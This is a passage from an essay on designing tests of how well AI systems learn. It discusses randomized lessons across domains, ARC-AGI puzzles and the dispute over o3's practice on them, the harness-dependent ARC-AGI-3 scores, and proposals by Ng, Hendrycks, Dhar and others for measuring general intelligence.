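| 300 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Base X does better after 1,000 examples, but Y gets more out of a short lesson of 100, so testing at only one of these points would favor one base over the other. Averaging the five scores rewards both quick learning and a high final level. The examiner must judge how much weight each deserves, and should do so before seeing any results.

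The summary score is the mean of these averages over all 20 domains. Each part has a rough counterpart in Chollet's formula. The number of examples stands in for E, the unseen cases keep GD from being zero, and the random draw keeps the lesson's specific content out of P.

The number of domains limits how precise the summary can be. If a base's scores vary between domains with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average over 20 domains estimates how it would do in similar domains with a standard error of about 0.07. Training more copies in the same 20 domains would hardly reduce this error. To halve it, someone would have to invent enough new domains to bring the total to 80.

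### What the ARC puzzles assume

ARC-AGI is the main existing attempt at a test of this kind. Each of its coloured-grid puzzles is a very short lesson followed by a quiz on a new case. In Chollet's original version, a puzzle has 3.3 worked examples on average, and the test-taker gets three tries at the answer. He wrote 400 puzzles for training and 600 for evaluation, and kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private.

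Chollet also listed the knowledge that the puzzles assume, based on a theory of what people are born knowing. The list covers solid objects that persist and affect each other by contact, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as distance and inside versus outside. The puzzles avoid words and learned symbols, including arrows. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with roughly the same relevant knowledge. He wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems that start with more, which, taken literally, rules out every large language model.

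Keeping puzzles private stops a designer from storing their answers, but the designer can still build in the kinds of rule that the puzzles use, as with the list of 1,024 rules for the switch panel. Chollet didn't expect people to improve by practising on the training puzzles, though he said somebody would have to check this.

Machines can improve a great deal from such practice. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. The model solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles after little more than four hours on one graphics processor. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, it solved about 17 percent. These are the company's own figures, but if they are right, a system that can't read English can do well on the original puzzles. Cognizant had designed the model around the puzzles' two-dimensional grids,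 so some of the relevant knowledge came from its engineers.

### The dispute over o3

An earlier argument over o3, an OpenAI model that did extremely well on the first ARC-AGI, was also about practice. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on 75 percent of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 puzzles. The foundation had not yet tested a version without this training, so it didn't know how much the training had helped.

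*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, a forum post, argued that o3 had taken a different test from other language models, because they had to work out an unfamiliar kind of puzzle for themselves, while people had trained o3 on that kind. Commenters replied that a public training set is there for training, and that nobody had complained when the previous top-scoring system was trained only on ARC puzzles. One added that people also need practice or a demonstration before they can do most valuable work.

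The post's author conceded that "cheated" was the wrong word, but maintained that o3's score wasn't comparable with those of models that hadn't practised. According to the post, people at OpenAI denied fine-tuning o3 for the test. The author took this to mean only that OpenAI hadn't made a special version, and thought the puzzles could still have been part of o3's general training.

Training on the public puzzles was not cheating under Chollet's rules, since he assumed that every test-taker would have the whole training set. The complaint about comparisons is much stronger. OpenAI could have settled it by training one copy of a base model on the 300 puzzles and another on 300 puzzles of a different kind, then testing both on the private set. A third copy, trained only on the answer format, could have tested how much of the benefit came from learning the format, which the commenters also disagreed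 about.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the test-taker examples. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the test-taker has to gather its own information by playing simple games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step the test-taker sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal.

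The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline. A system gets 100 percent if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline. The number of actions indicates how much experience the system needed, so this score is closer to Chollet's formula than a count of solved puzzles would be.

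The best language model score at the release was only 0.50 percent, according to ARC Prize's rescoring in April. Zeng and colleagues put that figure at 0.51 percent and report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 percent by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on its *harness*, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves.

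With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses the record when it gets long. The table shows some of ARC Prize's results on its unpublished games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
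| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9 percent score to claim that Astra "saturates" the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing this score with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still about eight times Sol's score.

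OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its claim. ARC Prize still reports both figures, because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes, and because the Standard harness treats all companies' models alike.

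### What Astra's score can show about learning

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra must have gotten information from the games, since it had no other way to find out what was on the screen or where an object had moved.

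But the number of actions leaves out what Astra learned before the first move. Someone who has played a thousand puzzle games will also need fewer moves than a beginner. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Such a sudden improvement could mean that the model recognised a familiar type of game, similar to the task recognition that Pan and colleagues found. However, people also improve suddenly when they have a real insight.

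To find out more, one copy of the system could play the early levels of game A and a second copy the early levels of game B, and both could then attempt the last level of each game. If the second copy did as well as the first on A's last level, the first would have learned little that it needed from A's early levels. If the second did worse, those levels probably helped the first, though they might only have reminded it of a game it already knew.

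To rule that out, the examiner would have to change the games at random after freezing the base. Shuffling what four buttons do isn't enough, because there are only 24 arrangements and a system can discover the right one in a few moves. The examiner would also have to randomize things like which objects are dangerous, what opens each door and what counts as winning.

The examiner would have to freeze the harness too, because people can put knowledge into it. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened and use it to plan. They left the models' parameters unchanged and report scores of about 99 percent on the public games with two of Anthropic's Claude models, and 95.35 percent with Sol. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores. Anyone can study the public games, and the team reran games that scored below 80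 and kept the better result, which raises the average. Even so, a large part of the improvement probably came from the investigation method the researchers supplied.

No later result had changed this picture by October 28, when the news site EconoTimes (2026) repeated Astra's two scores. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. By the standard of the 20-domain design, ARC-AGI-3's many games arguably cover only one or two domains.

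### Learning a job and remembering it

In *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (January 2026), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which involves much longer lessons. A judge designs several days of work for a test-taker, either a program or a skilled person, using a computer with internet access. The judge might train the test-taker as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with feedback along the way. The program passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

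Ng's test is meant to show whether a system can do useful work, so a program that already knew how to run a call centre would pass without learning anything from the training. The judge could make it a good test of learning by inventing a company with 50 kinds of complaint and choosing at random which of four departments handles each. The training would then contain 100 bits that no program could know in advance. Giving the same test to a copy trained for a different invented company would show how much of the performance came from general experience of customer service.

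*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has a separate score for whether a system keeps what it learns. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten equally weighted abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. One of them is *long-term memory storage*, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and retain it. The tasks include recalling the gist of a story, repeating a short text exactly after a delay, and continuing to follow a correction without a reminder.

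The total score rose from 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, to 57 percent for GPT-5, from 2025, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the measured ability closest to lasting learning. Those zeros apply to the models as people ordinarily use them, with their parameters fixed. Chang and colleagues' experiments with the invented government of Mars showed that further training can store new facts in a language model. A memory score therefore depends on whether the examiner allows retraining, saved notes or neither, just as the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness.

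### Objections about knowledge and usefulness

Hendrycks and colleagues also give a tenth of the marks for general knowledge, which suggests an objection to measuring learning alone. People usually think of knowledge as part of intelligence, so it seems odd to mark a system down for being well informed. This is a fair criticism of Chollet's formula, which counts relevant knowledge against a system. It applies much less to random lessons, which rule out only prior knowledge of the specific answers. Knowing 40 languages may help a base learn an invented one faster, and the base gets full credit for the faster learning.

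Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world but not for built-in ways of learning, because he thinks intelligence consists of those. He admits that the line between the two is subjective. Psychologists deal with the problem by distinguishing *crystallised* intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, from *fluid* intelligence, which is the ability to handle new problems. An examiner could similarly report both what a base knows and how well it learns.

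People who use these systems may not care about either distinction. A company that needs French letters translated has no reason to ask when its program learned French, and the pretender would do the job. Chollet agrees that a test of skill is enough when the task is fixed and known in advance. A test of learning becomes useful when the company brings out new products, changes its procedures or wants to use the program for something its developers never considered. A buyer impressed by the pretender's fast progress in French would then be disappointed.

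Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to measuring intelligence at all. They found that models' scores on ARC-AGI had little connection with people's preferences between chatbots, or with performance on practical tasks such as question answering. They suggest measuring a model's *generality* directly, as its average performance over the range of tasks that matter:

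E_G(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is how often each task comes up. They argue that this measure needs no fixed list of important tasks and no hidden quantity called intelligence.

Their evidence is a problem for ARC-AGI, because Chollet says that a good benchmark should demonstrably predict success on real tasks. It is less of a problem for tests of learning in general. People's preferences between chatbots depend on what the models already know and how they write, whereas a learning score should predict how well a model does after being taught something, which researchers would need to test separately.

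The formula can also measure learning. If each task consists of a lesson and a quiz, and f is the learning score s, then E_G is the summary score of the 20-domain design. If the tasks have no lessons, the formula gives the same credit for remembering and learning, and its result will be out of date once the range of tasks changes. Dhar and colleagues answer that evaluators can draw a new sample of tasks, but evaluators would then find out how a model copes with a change only after the change has happened.

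Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, Γ = 1/S, where S is how widely a model's successes spread over tasks of different difficulty. They want to distinguish a model that reliably solves everything up to some difficulty from one with scattered successes. But Γ can't be used alone, because it can be higher for a weaker model. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has an S of about 0.29, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has an S of about 9.1, so the weaker model's Γ is more than 30 times as high.

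### One scale for unlike minds

All these summaries require someone to decide how much each domain should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no best way to do this. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, even within a single subject. Any chosen set of tasks and weights can give a precise score, but an equally sensible set can give a very different one.

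The choice of weights can change which base ranks higher. Suppose one base has learning scores of 0.9 for languages and 0.2 for games, and another has 0.5 for both. With equal weights, the first base averages 0.55 and the second 0.50. If games count twice as much as languages, the first base's average drops to 0.43, while the second's stays at 0.50.

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid human bias by basing the weights on program length, but their result still depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet gives up on a universal scale. He argues that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can currently define and assess meaningfully. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call this choice anthropocentric, and Chollet says openly that it is.

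Their objection succeeds against a single number meant to rank all minds, but an examiner can still report a learning curve for each domain. If one base learns better than another in every domain, it ranks higher whatever the weights. If each base learns better in some domains, the examiner can publish the curves along with the summary so that readers can apply their own weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that excellent results on one type of task don't establish broad ability, and that a few silly errors don't disprove it. Both are reasons to prefer a test that covers many domains over one with many questions of the same kind.

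### Testing people and closed models

To say that a machine learns as well as a person, the examiner has to test people too. People can't be copied or reset, and as one commenter on o3 remarked, nobody wipes their memories between puzzles. But randomly assigning people to groups can serve the same purpose as copying a program. Half the volunteers study version A of a lesson, half study version B, and everyone takes a quiz that the examiner marks against both versions. Because the content is random, volunteers can only guess at a version they haven't seen, just as a program would.

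Each volunteer's score on the studied version minus their score on the unstudied one is an estimate of what they learned. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 100 volunteers has a standard error of 2 points. The average measures how well people of that kind learn, which is enough for a comparison with a machine, but it can't show how any one volunteer would have done with another lesson. People and programs also start with different background knowledge, so the comparison is fairest in domains where neither has much of an advantage.

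Closed models are harder to test, because their developers don't let outsiders download or retrain them. An examiner can still put a lesson in the prompt and treat each new conversation as a fresh copy, if the system carries no memories from one to the next. This tests learning from a prompt, but shows little about what the model would retain after fine-tuning. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service, but the examiner then has to send them the lesson and trust that every copy started from the same base.

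Outsiders also can't fingerprint files they don't have, so they can't confirm that the model was frozen before they wrote the lessons. Randomly drawn content still gives some protection, because a developer can't train a model on it before the draw. With an open model, the examiner can run the whole 20-domain design on private machines. With a closed one, the developer would have to let an independent examiner work inside the company, with enough access to freeze the base, make the copies and train them.
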